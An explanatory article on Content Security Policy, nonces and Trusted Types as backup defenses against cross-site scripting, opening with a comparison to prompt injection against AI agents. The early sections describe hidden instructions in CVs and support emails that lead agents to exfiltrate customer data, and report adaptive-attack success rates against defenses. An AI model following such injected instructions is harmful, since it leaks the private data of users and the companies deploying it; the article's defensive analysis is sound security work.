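# Content Security Policy and egress restriction as a second line of defense against injection

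## Injection, escaping and the second line of defense

Injection attacks exploit software that mixes its own instructions with outside text. An attacker supplies what should be plain data, such as a comment or an email, and the software runs it as a command. Web developers' first line of defense is escaping, which rewrites untrusted text so that a browser displays it instead of running it. Their second is Content Security Policy (CSP), a set of rules that limits the damage when escaping fails. AI agents, which are language models that read material and act through tools such as a web browser or an email account, have a similar weakness, but their builders have no first defense as dependable as escaping. Much of the protection therefore has to come from limiting what a misled agent can do, including restricting egress, the network traffic that leaves a program.

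### How a page confuses data with code

A web page reaches the browser as one string of HTML, in which some characters are text to display and others are markup that controls how the browser treats that text. Suppose a recipe site prints readers' comments under each dish, and one reader types `This needs <b>much</b> more salt`. If the site copies the comment into the page unchanged, the browser treats `<b>` as markup and displays "much" in bold. The result is harmless, but a stranger has given the browser an instruction that it cannot distinguish from those written by the site's developers.

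HTML also has a tag for scripts, which are programs that run inside a page. A script in a comment would run in the browser of everyone who opened the recipe, with the same access to the page as the site's own scripts. This is cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an outsider's text runs as script inside a page the visitor trusts. The *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a developer guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP, lists account impersonation and theft of sensitive data among the consequences.

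Escaping removes the ambiguity by replacing certain characters with codes before the site prints the comment. `<` becomes `&lt;`, `>` becomes `&gt;`, and the ampersand and the two kinds of quotation mark are replaced in the same way. The browser displays the codes as the original characters but doesn't treat them as markup, so visitors see any tags in the comment as plain text. The method is dependable because the rules browsers use to recognize markup are fixed and public. In text between two tags, only these five characters matter, and once the site has replaced them, nothing else in the comment can be read as markup.

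Escaping is hard to apply correctly everywhere because web addresses, style rules and text inside a script each have their own grammar and need their own form of escaping. OWASP warns that using the wrong form can itself introduce a weakness, and that in a few places, such as directly inside a script, no form is safe. Modern web frameworks escape automatically but let developers bypass this, and developers sometimes have good reason to do so. A recipe site that allows bold type, for example, cannot escape everything. It has to remove the dangerous markup and keep the rest, using filtering software that needs regular updates because people keep finding ways past it.

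An application that inserts outside text in 2,000 places is open to XSS if it handles just one of them incorrectly. In *Reshaping web defenses with strict Content Security Policy* (2016), Google acknowledged that in complex applications such bugs "inevitably slip by" both automatic escaping and scanners. Even Google's own products had them, and the company had paid outside researchers more than $1.2 million over the previous two years for reporting them.

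### A protection for when the first one fails

Defense in depth means adding a protection that works when an earlier one has failed. CSP does this against XSS. The site sends rules with the page, and the browser enforces them. The rules determine which scripts may run (for instance, only those that carry a nonce, a random value that the site renews at each page load) and where the page may load images and other material from. If the recipe site's developers forget to escape comments, a script in a comment still reaches the visitor's browser, but the browser does not run it because the rules do not allow it. The developers still have to fix the bug, but it does much less harm in the meantime.

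The World Wide Web Consortium's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft of the standard, describes CSP as "not intended as a first line of defense" against injected content and recommends it as defense in depth. OWASP gives the same advice because developers easily make mistakes when they write a policy. A team that stops escaping because it has a CSP is left with only the weaker of the two defenses.

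### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An agent can fall into the same confusion when it reads ordinary language. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the agent will read while working, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attack is called "indirect" because the attacker never needs access to the agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV asking for approval, and the model follows that text as an instruction when it should have assessed it as part of the CV.

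David C argues that this flaw's resemblance to familiar web security flaws is misleading. An application can prevent SQL injection, the same flaw in database queries, by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Escaping does something comparable for a web page. Both cures work because the database and the browser process instructions differently from data, so there is a boundary to enforce. A language model has no such boundary. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the CV as one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts what comes next. There is also no short list of characters to escape, because any sentence might be an instruction, and an instruction can be phrased in endless ways.

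Developers have still tried to mark the boundary between trusted and untrusted text through the wording of prompts. Spotlighting uses special markers to set the two apart, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested both techniques, along with ten other defenses against prompt injection or against jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get around a model's rules. The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark for agents succeeded against the two techniques as rarely as 1% of the time. When an automated attacker could revise its attempts based on what had failed, its success rate rose above 95% for both. People in a competition with more than 500 participants also broke both defenses, hundreds of times in total.

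The low figures came from attacks that nobody had designed to beat these defenses. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the same gap for a partly different set of defenses. The strongest of them held up well against fixed attacks, but attackers who could watch the results and adjust succeeded in up to 50% of cases. The 50% figure comes from 40 cases that the researchers describe as a vulnerable subset, so it probably overstates the average risk.

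Developers have since made the models themselves much harder to mislead. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that attacks on browser agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. In September 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark of attacks collected from public competitions. Attackers had a 0.1% chance of succeeding on a single attempt and a 1.0% chance within 15 attempts. In a tougher test, the security firm Gray Swan trained an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against Fable 5.1. The program succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios, and in 18 when Anthropic switched on additional detectors for injected text. Against Claude Sonnet 5 without those detectors, it succeeded in only 7, so robustness varies considerably even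 among one developer's models.

Anthropic fairly calls this test deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely know the exact setting they are attacking, and 200 attempts are likely to draw attention. But, as Anthropic also points out, attackers can send one email to a thousand inboxes. If the benchmark's rate of 0.1% carried over to real mail, a thousand such emails would on average produce one success. Resistance that works 99.9% of the time is a considerable achievement, but it is a different sort of protection from escaping a bracket, which works every time. It is also hard to see how a developer could show that the remaining 0.1% of attacks no longer succeeded. OpenAI has described prompt injection as a "long-term AI security challenge", and Fortune (2025) quoted the company's view that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

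David C advises designers to assume that a successful injection lets the attacker do anything the agent's tools can do, and to constrain those tools with safeguards that do not depend on a language model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) offers some support from a related problem, protecting secrets that developers had written into a model's standing instructions. Five defenses that relied on a model, each used alone, failed badly within 300 rounds of attack. A filter in ordinary code that blocked any answer containing text from those instructions had no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

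The contrast is smaller than it looks. The researchers, most of whom work for a company that sells security testing, counted a leak only when text from the instructions appeared word for word, which is exactly what the filter blocked. When they combined the other defenses without the filter, 5,000 attacks extracted a few fragments and none of the secrets. Still, no wording can change the result of a fixed comparison, which is the property the agent's builder wants from a second line of defense.

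### The lethal trifecta

The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", has given the most widely useful account of when an injection leads to stolen data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written or altered;
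- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry data away.

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted material, and can communicate outward. If it has no private data, there is nothing worth stealing, and if it reads only trusted material, the attacker has no way to give it instructions. An agent that cannot communicate outward may follow hidden instructions and collect every password it can find, but it cannot send them to the attacker. Completely removing any one of these elements therefore prevents the theft, however persuasive the attacker's text is, without relying on the model's judgment.

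Builders tend to restrict the third element, the agent's ability to send data out, because the other two are usually the reason for having the agent. Willison listed 17 products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out, which did not stop the models from following injected instructions.

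The trifecta covers only data theft, but an agent that cannot send anything out can still delete files or approve a payment. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses broader terms from conventional security engineering. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability, such as sending data to a stranger, that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

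### An assistant with a support inbox

Suppose a company lets an assistant handle its support inbox. The assistant reads incoming messages and earlier correspondence, opens web pages to check on deliveries, runs code to go through the spreadsheets that customers attach, and sends replies. A message arrives that looks like a complaint about a late parcel. Below the complaint, in type that a human reader would not notice, the message contains a request for the assistant to gather other customers' details and send them to an outside address.

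*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants. Such messages need not look suspicious. OpenAI describes one from 2025 that read like routine office correspondence and worked in half of its tests. OpenAI argues that spotting such a message is as hard as spotting a lie, and often the filter lacks the context to do it.

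All three of Willison's elements are present. The inbox contains two of them, the customers' private details and the attacker's message, and the company cannot remove either without closing the service. It also cannot cut the assistant off from the outside, because the assistant's job is to answer customers. Even a rule that the assistant may reply only to the person who wrote does not help when that person is the attacker. The remaining option is to narrow the assistant's powers, which its builders can do at three points.

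Second-line defenses can control what runs. On a web page, this is CSP's best-known task. For the assistant, it means confining the code it writes and executes to a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. No such control can block the hidden passage itself, because it is ordinary prose that takes effect when the model reads it, and text has no equivalent of the nonce that marks a script as trusted.

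They can also control what data leaves. Customer records that the assistant has gathered are useless to the attacker until they reach a place where the attacker can read them. A web page can leak data through something as minor as a request for an image, and CSP has directives, the individual rules of a policy, for several such routes. The assistant has more routes, including the address of a web page it opens, an image or link in its answer, a connection that its code makes, and an email. Willison considers the possibilities "almost limitless".

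Finally, they can control what the assistant may do. An unearned refund or a deleted complaint does damage even if no data leaves the company. The harness, the ordinary software that carries out the model's tool calls, can refuse such actions. OpenAI compares the assistant to a human support worker who can grant refunds. The employer expects customers to fool the worker sometimes, so the payment system caps the amount. The same cap limits what a deceived assistant can give away, although a fraudulent refund below it will still go through.

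## How Content Security Policy decides which scripts may run

When a browser applies CSP to a script, it checks where the script came from or whether the site has marked the script as its own. It does not examine what the script does or try to determine whether an attacker wrote it.

### One page load, step by step

When a visitor opens a dish on the recipe site, the server sends the page together with some headers, which are short lines of information for the browser. One of them contains the policy:

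```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self' https://cdn.example.com; object-src 'none'
```

This policy has two directives, separated by a semicolon. `script-src` governs scripts and is followed by its source list. `'self'` stands for the recipe site's own address, and `https://cdn.example.com` is another host that the site loads shared files from. `object-src 'none'` forbids plug-ins such as the old Flash player, which could run scripts.

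The server sends the policy in a header because a bug that lets attackers add text to the page does not normally let them change the headers. A site can also put a policy in a meta tag in the page, but W3C prefers the header, partly because a policy in the page does not apply to content before it.

The browser first parses the policy by splitting it at the semicolons. In each piece, the first word is the directive's name and the rest is its source list. If a directive appears twice, the browser uses the first and ignores the second. If there is no `script-src`, the browser uses the general directive `default-src`, and if that is missing too, the policy doesn't restrict where scripts come from.

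The browser then checks each script as it reaches it in the page. For an external script, where the tag gives only the address of a file, the browser consults the policy before it requests the file, again if the server redirects the request, and once more when the response arrives. An inline script is written into the page itself and needs no request, so the browser checks it just before it would run. Event handlers, which are bits of code attached to a button or an image, also count as inline, as do links that contain a script instead of an address.

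If a script fails the check, the browser skips it and continues with the rest of the page. It can also send a report to an address the site has chosen, including the first 40 characters of a refused inline script if the policy asks for them. Developers use the same reports to test a policy by sending it in the `Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only` header, which makes the browser report violations without blocking anything. The reports show which of the site's own scripts the policy would block.

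### The first design: a list of hosts

Stamm, Sterne and Markham proposed the system at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, in *Reining in the Web with Content Security Policy* (2010). Because a browser cannot distinguish a site's own inline scripts from injected ones, they wanted developers to move every script into a separate file and list the hosts that could supply such files. The browser would then refuse all inline scripts. It would also disable `eval` and similar functions, which run text as code, because that text often comes from untrusted sources.

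Under these rules, an attacker who injects a script tag to run their own code must also point the tag at a file on an approved host and control what that file contains.

Stamm and his coauthors converted a private copy of Mozilla's add-ons website to find out how much work the rules would create. A first scan found 125 inline scripts, 182 event handlers, 18 links containing script and 58 uses of `eval`. The conversion took about four hours, although none of the three had worked on the site before. They then planted an inline script and an image from another domain, and their modified Firefox blocked both.

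Other researchers had already suggested ways of approving scripts individually. With BEEP, the browser computed a fingerprint of each script and ran only those the site expected. Noncespaces put a random mark on the site's own markup so that injected markup could be recognized. Stamm and colleagues objected that BEEP did not restrict images, style sheets or plug-ins, and that Noncespaces worked only with one strict dialect of HTML. Their objections were reasonable, but CSP later adopted versions of both ideas because the list of hosts proved weaker.

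### Why an approved host is too much to trust

An entry such as `https://cdn.example.com` matches every file on that host, so an attacker who can inject a script tag can load any of them, even if the developers added the entry for a single file.

*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) describes several kinds of ordinary content that make this dangerous. Some web services build a script partly from text in the request, so whoever writes the request influences what the script does. Some popular programming libraries carry out instructions they find in the page's HTML, including injected text that the browser had treated as harmless. An uploaded file or an error message can also happen to be readable as a script.

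None of this is a flaw in the host, because it becomes a problem only when another site puts the host on its list. The host's owner may never have heard of that site and has no reason to change anything. The site's developers would have to vet everything on every host they approve, and keep checking as the hosts add more. The four researchers, all at Google, found that most policies then in use gave no real protection, often for this reason.

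Narrower entries helped less than one would expect. The second version of CSP let developers approve a single folder or file on a host, but browsers ignore the folder or file once a server has redirected the request. This protects privacy, because a hostile page could otherwise learn where another site had sent the visitor by observing which requests the policy blocked. But many sites have a page that forwards visitors to other addresses, and one such page on an approved host lets an attacker load all the files that the narrower entry was supposed to exclude.

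Google found that these lists needed a lot of upkeep. In February 2015 it gave Google Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users, a policy based mainly on a list of hosts. Its engineers made five major changes to the policy that year to keep up with the application, and the list grew to 15 long entries. They tried to keep the list strict, but it had to include at least one of the services that build scripts from requests.

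### Approving scripts one at a time

With a nonce, the site can approve a script wherever it is hosted. The nonce is a random value that the server generates for each page load and puts in both the policy and the tag of every script that the site itself includes. The browser runs a script only if the two values match. Attackers who inject a tag do not know the nonce, and W3C recommends at least 128 random bits so that they cannot guess it. The server must never reuse a nonce, because an attacker could read it on one visit and put it in a script tag in a comment that other people will see later.

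A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text of a script, and changing a single character produces a different one. The site lists the hashes of its scripts in the policy, and the browser checks whether the hash of each inline script is on the list. Hashes suit pages that the server sends unchanged every time, since it cannot give those pages a new nonce for each response. For an external file, the script tag has to state the expected hash, and the browser checks the file against it once the file arrives.

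Both methods can break scripts that load other scripts. A map on a web page, for instance, may load more scripts as the visitor uses it. The library that loads them, often written by another company, does not have the site's nonce, so the browser would block the additional scripts and the map would stop working.

Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed the keyword `'strict-dynamic'` to solve this. It extends the approval of a running script to any script that it creates. An attacker who can only inject text into a page cannot benefit, because only a script that is already running can create another in this way. The keyword also makes the browser ignore any hosts in the script source list. The Google Maps Activities team already used nonces and could switch without rewriting code, and it had not needed to change the policy again by the time the paper appeared.

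A strict CSP is a policy that approves scripts by nonce or hash instead of by host. W3C's definition also includes `'strict-dynamic'`, but W3C advises developers to avoid the keyword where they can, because a trusted script sometimes chooses what to load based on text that an outsider can influence. With `'strict-dynamic'`, the browser accepts whatever the script chooses, whereas a list of hosts would limit the choice.

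### One policy and three scripts

Suppose the recipe site now sends this policy, with a nonce shortened for legibility:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'nonce-k8Qz3vT1' 'strict-dynamic'; object-src 'none'; base-uri 'none'
```

The last directive, `base-uri 'none'`, stops `<base>` tags from changing where the page's relative URLs point. Without it, an attacker who injected a `<base>` tag could make a script tag with a valid nonce and a relative URL load a file from somewhere else.

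For each external script, the browser looks for a matching nonce, then for a matching hash, and then for `'strict-dynamic'`. It compares the script's address with the approved hosts only if `'strict-dynamic'` is absent. The checks for inline scripts lead to the same results here.

The site's own script comes first:

```
<script nonce="k8Qz3vT1" src="/recipes.js"></script>
```

The nonce in the tag matches the one in the policy, so the browser fetches the file and runs it. It would do the same if the file were on a different host.

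A reader's comment further down the page contains a script tag that the site did not escape. The tag has no nonce, and the policy lists no hashes. `'strict-dynamic'` does not allow the script either, because the tag came from the page's HTML rather than from a script that was already running. The browser therefore blocks the script, whether its code is in the comment or in a separate file. Including a nonce copied from the page before posting the comment would not work, because the server has since generated a new one.

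Meanwhile, `recipes.js` has started running and creates a script element that loads a unit converter from another company's server. The new element has no nonce and matches no hash, but `'strict-dynamic'` allows it because a running script created it. If `recipes.js` had instead written the tag into the page as HTML, the browser would have blocked it, as it did the tag in the comment.

### The keyword that switches the protection off

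Many older sites have hundreds of inline scripts and event handlers, and the keyword `'unsafe-inline'` lets them adopt CSP without rewriting them. It permits every inline script on the page, including any that an attacker has injected. Even a careful list of allowed hosts does not block an injected inline script, because the script does not need a file from any host. Weichselbaum and colleagues add that once a script runs, it can get around the restrictions in all the other directives.

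It is therefore surprising that well-designed policies often contain the keyword. The reason is compatibility with old browsers. Consider this directive:

```
script-src 'nonce-k8Qz3vT1' 'strict-dynamic' https: 'unsafe-inline'
```

A browser that supports only the first version of CSP does not support nonces. It applies `'unsafe-inline'` and `https:`, which permits scripts from any HTTPS address, so the page works but has practically no protection from XSS. A browser that supports the second version uses the nonce and ignores `'unsafe-inline'`, but it still accepts external scripts from any HTTPS address. A current browser also supports `'strict-dynamic'` and ignores both `'unsafe-inline'` and `https:`.

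Under W3C's rule, a nonce, a hash or `'strict-dynamic'` in the source list cancels `'unsafe-inline'` for scripts. Otherwise, inline scripts without a nonce would still run, making nonces pointless. The rule can surprise developers who add a nonce to an old policy that relies on `'unsafe-inline'`, because every inline script without the nonce stops working.

Event handlers remain a problem because they are not script tags and cannot have a nonce. Developers have to move the code into an approved script. If they can't, the keyword `'unsafe-hashes'` lets them approve individual handlers by fingerprint, but a fingerprint covers only the code's text, not when or how it runs. W3C gives the example of a handler that transfers money when the visitor clicks a link. An attacker could insert the same approved code as a script that runs without a click. W3C therefore advises modern sites to avoid this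 keyword.

### Two policies on one response

Within one source list, a script needs to match only one entry. A site that adds a host to a list containing a nonce has therefore loosened its policy, because files from that host no longer need the nonce. To require both, the site has to send two policies, either in separate headers or in one header with a comma between them:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self', script-src 'nonce-k8Qz3vT1'; object-src 'none'; base-uri 'none'
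```

The browser enforces each policy independently, so a script has to pass both. *CSP*, a conference talk about Google's experience (Weichselbaum and Spagnuolo, 2019), goes through the possible results for external scripts. A file from the site's own address with the right nonce runs. The same file without the nonce fails the second policy, and a file from another host fails the first even if its tag has the right nonce. If the site had put `'self'` and the nonce into a single list, all three would have run.

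The comma is easy to get wrong. If it were a semicolon, the browser would parse the header as one policy with two `script-src` directives and ignore the second, including its nonce. The pair above also blocks all inline scripts, even those with the right nonce, because the first policy does not permit any. A site that needs inline scripts can add `'unsafe-inline'` to the first policy, which does no harm as long as the second still requires a nonce.

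Mozilla's *Security/CSP/Design Considerations* explains why the designers chose this rule. A company's network administrators and web developers are often different people, and each group might add its own policy to the same response. The designers considered using only the first policy, only the second, or falling back on a fixed rule that blocked or allowed everything. They decided to enforce both so that either group could tighten the other's policy but never loosen it. A security team can therefore restrict scripts to certain hosts across the whole company, while the developers of each application manage their own nonces.

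### Trusted Types

Nonces stop scripts that the site did not approve, but an approved script can still have security flaws. Suppose the recipe site's script reads a language code from the page's address and loads the matching translation file. Anyone can send a visitor a link with something else in place of the code. If the script does not check the value, it may load a file the attacker chose, and `'strict-dynamic'` allows this because a trusted script made the request.

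Security engineers call such attacks DOM-based XSS, after the browser's internal model of the page. The dangerous text may never reach the server, in which case escaping there cannot remove it. The Daily Swig's *Google checks rise of DOM XSS with Trusted Types* quoted Google engineer Krzysztof Kotowicz as saying that 50 to 60% of the XSS bugs in the company's applications now came from code that runs in the browser.

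Browsers have dozens of functions that can turn text into active content. MDN's *Trusted Types API* divides them into those that treat the text as HTML, those that run it as a script and those that use it as the address of a script. By default they all accept an ordinary string, wherever it came from. Trusted Types make them accept only what W3C's *Trusted Types* (2024) calls "non-spoofable, typed values".

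Developers first write functions that make text safe. A function for HTML might strip out dangerous markup, and one for script addresses might accept only a few known files. The browser wraps each result in a special object, such as `TrustedHTML`, to show that the text has passed through the function. The site then adds the directive `require-trusted-types-for 'script'` to its CSP. If any code on the page then passes a plain string to one of the dangerous functions, the browser raises an error instead of using the string. Another directive, `trusted-types`, lists the names under which code may register safety functions, so that a forgotten library cannot add a more lenient one.

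Developers can define a default function to handle plain strings that old code still uses. The browser passes each string to this function, which can clean it and record where it came from so that the developers can find the code and rewrite it. The rewritten code also helps visitors with older browsers that don't enforce these rules, because it cleans the text before using it.

Trusted Types are closer to escaping than the rest of CSP is, because they stop developers from skipping the step of sanitizing text rather than catching an attack after that step has failed. A reviewer then has to read a few safety functions instead of tracking down every place where text might become code. Those functions can still be wrong. The security researcher Michał Bentkowski told The Daily Swig that one might contain a mistake or rely on filtering software that an attacker can bypass.

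Adoption of Trusted Types was slow outside Google, which has used them since 2019. Mozilla engineers worried that the "inherent complexity" of Trusted Types would deter smaller websites. Chrome and related browsers supported them first, and Safari followed with version 26. Wang (2025), in *Intent to ship*, then announced that Firefox would enable them by default in version 148. All major browser engines have supported them since February 2026, according to web.dev's *February 2026 Baseline monthly digest* (2026).

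### What each kind of policy covers

Weichselbaum and Spagnuolo compared several policies by where an attacker's text can end up. The table gives a shortened version of their results.

| Where the attacker's text ends up | Nonce with `'strict-dynamic'` | Nonce only | Nonce only, plus a second policy listing hosts | Trusted Types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The page's HTML, as a script tag, event handler or script link | Covered | Covered | Covered | Partly |
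| A string passed to `eval` | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The text of a script that a trusted script creates | Open | Partly | Partly | Covered |
| The address of a script that a trusted script creates | Open | Partly | Covered | Covered |
| A template that the page's framework evaluates | Open | Open | Open | Partly |

Trusted Types cover only part of the page's HTML because they apply to text that a script inserts in the browser. They don't stop a script in a comment that the server has already written into the page, but nonces are good at stopping these, so the two methods work best together. A policy with nonces alone fails in the third and fourth rows only if the site's own code puts the nonce on a script whose text or address an attacker has influenced.

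The result in the `eval` row depends on the site being able to do without that function. Many sites need it and add the keyword `'unsafe-eval'`, which leaves this route open. The stricter policies also take more work. With nonces alone, every library that loads further scripts must pass on the nonce, and a site often cannot make another company's library do so. Weichselbaum and Spagnuolo called nonces combined with `'strict-dynamic'` the "sweet spot" between effort and protection. They excluded policies based only on a list of hosts from the comparison and told developers not to use them.

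None of the policies fully covers the last row. Some frameworks, including the original AngularJS, search the page's text for expressions and evaluate them. The browser doesn't block this because the script is approved and the expressions look like ordinary text. Weichselbaum and Spagnuolo concluded that the fix has to come from the framework, for example by upgrading from AngularJS to Angular 2 or later.

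## How much cross-site scripting the policy has stopped

Whether CSP blocks an injected script depends on how well the site has written its policy. The largest survey of policies, from 2016, found that nearly all of them would have let such a script run. Google's own strict policies did much better against real bugs, according to a small record it has published.

### The 2016 survey

Weichselbaum and colleagues took their data from a Google search index of about 106 billion pages, 3.7% of which had a CSP. They counted distinct policies instead of sites, because many sites run the same software and send the same policy. Five e-commerce applications accounted for a million of the roughly 1.7 million hostnames with a CSP. Removing duplicates left 26,011 policies.

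A program then checked each policy for four weaknesses: `'unsafe-inline'` without a nonce, a missing restriction on plug-ins, entries that allowed scripts from any host, and approved hosts with content that an attacker could use to run code. To identify such hosts, the researchers searched the index for two common kinds of this content. They found 194,908 domains with services that build a script partly from the request, and 101,330 that hosted the AngularJS library. They describe the results as a lower bound because the program could not find weaknesses specific to one application.

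| | All distinct policies | Policies meant to restrict scripts | Of these, policies without an obvious flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of policies | 26,011 | 22,425 | 2,437 |
| `'unsafe-inline'` without a nonce | 84.38% | 87.63% | 0% |
| No restriction on plug-ins | 12.04% | 9.4% | 14.28% |
| Scripts allowed from any host | 22.12% | 21.48% | 0% |
| Unsafe host on the list | 75.81% | 79.17% | 41.65% |
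| An attacker could bypass the policy | 94.72% | 94.68% | 51.05% |

The first column includes policies in report-only mode and policies that were not meant to restrict scripts, but leaving them out hardly changes the result. Of the 22,425 policies meant to stop XSS, 1,193 passed every check.

Most policies failed because developers had allowed inline scripts. The main evidence against lists of hosts is in the last column, which covers policies whose developers had avoided the obvious mistakes. Attackers could still bypass half of these policies, usually through an approved host. Short lists were fairly safe, but the median policy approved 12 hosts, and 94.8% of policies with lists of that length failed.

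Of the 15 hosts that sites approved most often, 14 had unsafe content. On 12 of them, that content was enough to defeat the policy, and on the other two it worked only if the policy also allowed `eval`. Attackers could bypass 68% of all the policies using just ten hosts, and if those ten had removed their unsafe content, attackers could still have bypassed 66% using others. Seven of the ten belonged to Google, which ran the survey.

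The survey's most quoted figure is that 99.34% of hosts with a CSP got no protection from it against XSS. This is higher than 94.72% because it counts every hostname, so a policy that Alibaba used for more than 600,000 small shops counts more than 600,000 times. The lower figure is a better measure of how well developers were writing policies.

Both figures come from tests of policies, not of the sites behind them, so they don't measure how often attacks succeeded. A site with a useless policy may have had no XSS bug to exploit. The check for a missing plug-in rule also matters less today, because browsers no longer run Flash, which made that omission dangerous.

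### What strict policies blocked at Google

Measuring how often a good policy works requires real bugs on pages that have one. Weichselbaum and Spagnuolo published data of this kind for the XSS bugs that outsiders reported to Google in 2018. The percentages in the last two rows are calculated from their counts.

| | Sensitive domains | Very sensitive domains |
|---|---|---|
| Valid XSS reports | 69 | 11 |
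| Reports on pages with a strict CSP | 20 | 9 |
| Bugs that CSP kept attackers from exploiting | 12 | 7 |
| Share blocked where a strict CSP was in place | 60% | 78% |
| Share blocked among all reports | 17% | 64% |

The two engineers presented this under the heading ">60% of XSS Blocked by CSP", a figure that covers only pages with the policy. Across all the sensitive domains, CSP blocked 12 of 69 bugs, or about 17%, because 49 of the bugs were on pages without a strict policy. The 60% figure is more useful to developers deciding whether to adopt a strict CSP, while the 17% figure is a better measure of how much protection Google's users got from it that year.

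Google enforced nonce-based policies on 62% of its outgoing traffic at the time, yet only 29% of the reported bugs were on pages with a strict CSP. This is probably because a few very popular applications produce much of the traffic, while many of the bugs were in less visited ones. An attacker can choose the least protected page on a domain, so coverage measured by traffic can overstate how well the domain is protected.

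If the 69 bugs include the 11 on very sensitive domains, as the talk implies, the other domains had 58. Only 11 of those 58 were on pages with a strict policy, and CSP blocked five of them (45%). That rate is well below the 78% on the very sensitive domains, but the numbers are too small to show that the other domains had worse policies.

The bug counts are too small to give precise rates anywhere in the table. If the bugs were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 78% for the 60% figure, and from about 45% to 94% for the 78% figure. They were not a random sample, because outside researchers choose where to look. Some researchers may also have given up on a bug when CSP stopped their test script, in which case the policy worked more often than the reports show. The figures do show that strict policies stopped attackers from exploiting real bugs that Google's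 other defenses had missed, and that the policies also failed fairly often.

Weichselbaum and Spagnuolo also examined the four bugs on very sensitive domains that CSP had not blocked. Two were on pages without a strict policy, and they judged that a strict policy would have blocked both. The other two got past the strict policy, but a second policy with a list of allowed hosts could have stopped them. Such lists can therefore add some protection when used with nonces.

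The work was slow even for a company with its own browser and a large security team. eWeek's *How Google Is Using Content Security Policy to Mitigate Web Flaws* quoted Jeremiah Grossman, founder of the conference where the two engineers spoke. He said Google needed 12 to 18 months to rework its scripts for CSP across roughly three quarters of its properties.

Coverage has grown a lot since then. Weichselbaum (2024), in *Google's Recipe for Scaling (Web) Security*, reported that Google enforced a strict CSP on more than 900 web applications, some of them internal. These included over 90% of the most sensitive applications, where an XSS bug could let an attacker take over a user's account. Weichselbaum said CSP had mitigated "many" XSS bugs but gave no counts to compare with those for 2018.

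### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

About one site in five now sends a CSP. The *Security* chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 Web Almanac, an annual survey of the web, put the share at 21.9%, up from 18.5% the year before. In *10 years of watching the web*, Report URI found a policy on 170,057 of the 819,002 popular sites that responded to its daily crawl on June 13, 2026, or 20.8%. The crawl had found about 1,400 sites with a policy in 2016. Report URI sells CSP monitoring, so it benefits if site owners think their policies need attention, but its counts come from public headers and it publishes the raw data.

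Many of these policies do not restrict scripts at all. HTTP Archive found that the two most common directives, each in 50 to 55% of policies, were `upgrade-insecure-requests` and `frame-ancestors`, neither of which prevents XSS. The first makes the browser use encrypted connections, and the second controls which other sites may embed the page.

This also explains most of the disagreement between the two sources about `'unsafe-inline'`, which HTTP Archive found in 92% of cases and Report URI in 46.8%. Report URI's figure is a percentage of all policies, including those with no rules for scripts. HTTP Archive must have counted only policies with a `script-src` directive. The six most common policies in its data have no such directive and make up about 66% of all policies on mobile pages, so the keyword could not appear in the script rules of 92% of all policies.

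If 50 of 100 policies had script rules, and 46 of those 50 contained `'unsafe-inline'`, the keyword would appear in 92% of policies with script rules and 46% of all policies. HTTP Archive would report the first figure and Report URI the second, and both would be right. Report URI may also have counted the keyword in rules for styles, where it does less harm. Nonces were slightly more common in Report URI's figures (24.7%) than in HTTP Archive's (about 20%), although dividing by all policies should have made them rarer, so the two crawls must also differ in other ways, such as the sites they reached.

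The 92% overstates how many sites are left open, because browsers ignore `'unsafe-inline'` when the policy also has a nonce. If 92% of policies with script rules have the keyword and about 20% have a nonce, at least 12% must have both. That leaves between 72% and 80% that allow any inline script to run, or slightly fewer because hashes have the same effect as nonces. The 2016 survey's figure for `'unsafe-inline'` without a nonce was 87.63%. It counted distinct policies instead of sites, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a modest improvement over nine years. Nonce use has grown much faster, from under 1% of script rules in 2016 to about 20%.

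The strongest settings are still rare on popular sites. Report URI found `'strict-dynamic'` in 1.6% of policies and a requirement for Trusted Types in 0.2%, or 318 sites. But HTTP Archive found one policy requiring Trusted Types in 12% of the CSP headers on mobile pages. The policy's reports go to an address connected with Android, and HTTP Archive had no direct explanation for its frequency. A single piece of software can skew measurements of the whole web, as with Alibaba's shops in 2016.

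### Why policies stay weak

Often nobody has a complete list of an old site's inline scripts. If the developers remove `'unsafe-inline'` and have missed a script, something on the site stops working. Everyone can see the breakage immediately, whereas removing the keyword helps only if the site has an XSS bug and someone tries to exploit it. Report URI reasonably calls keeping the keyword "the rational choice" for a team in this position.

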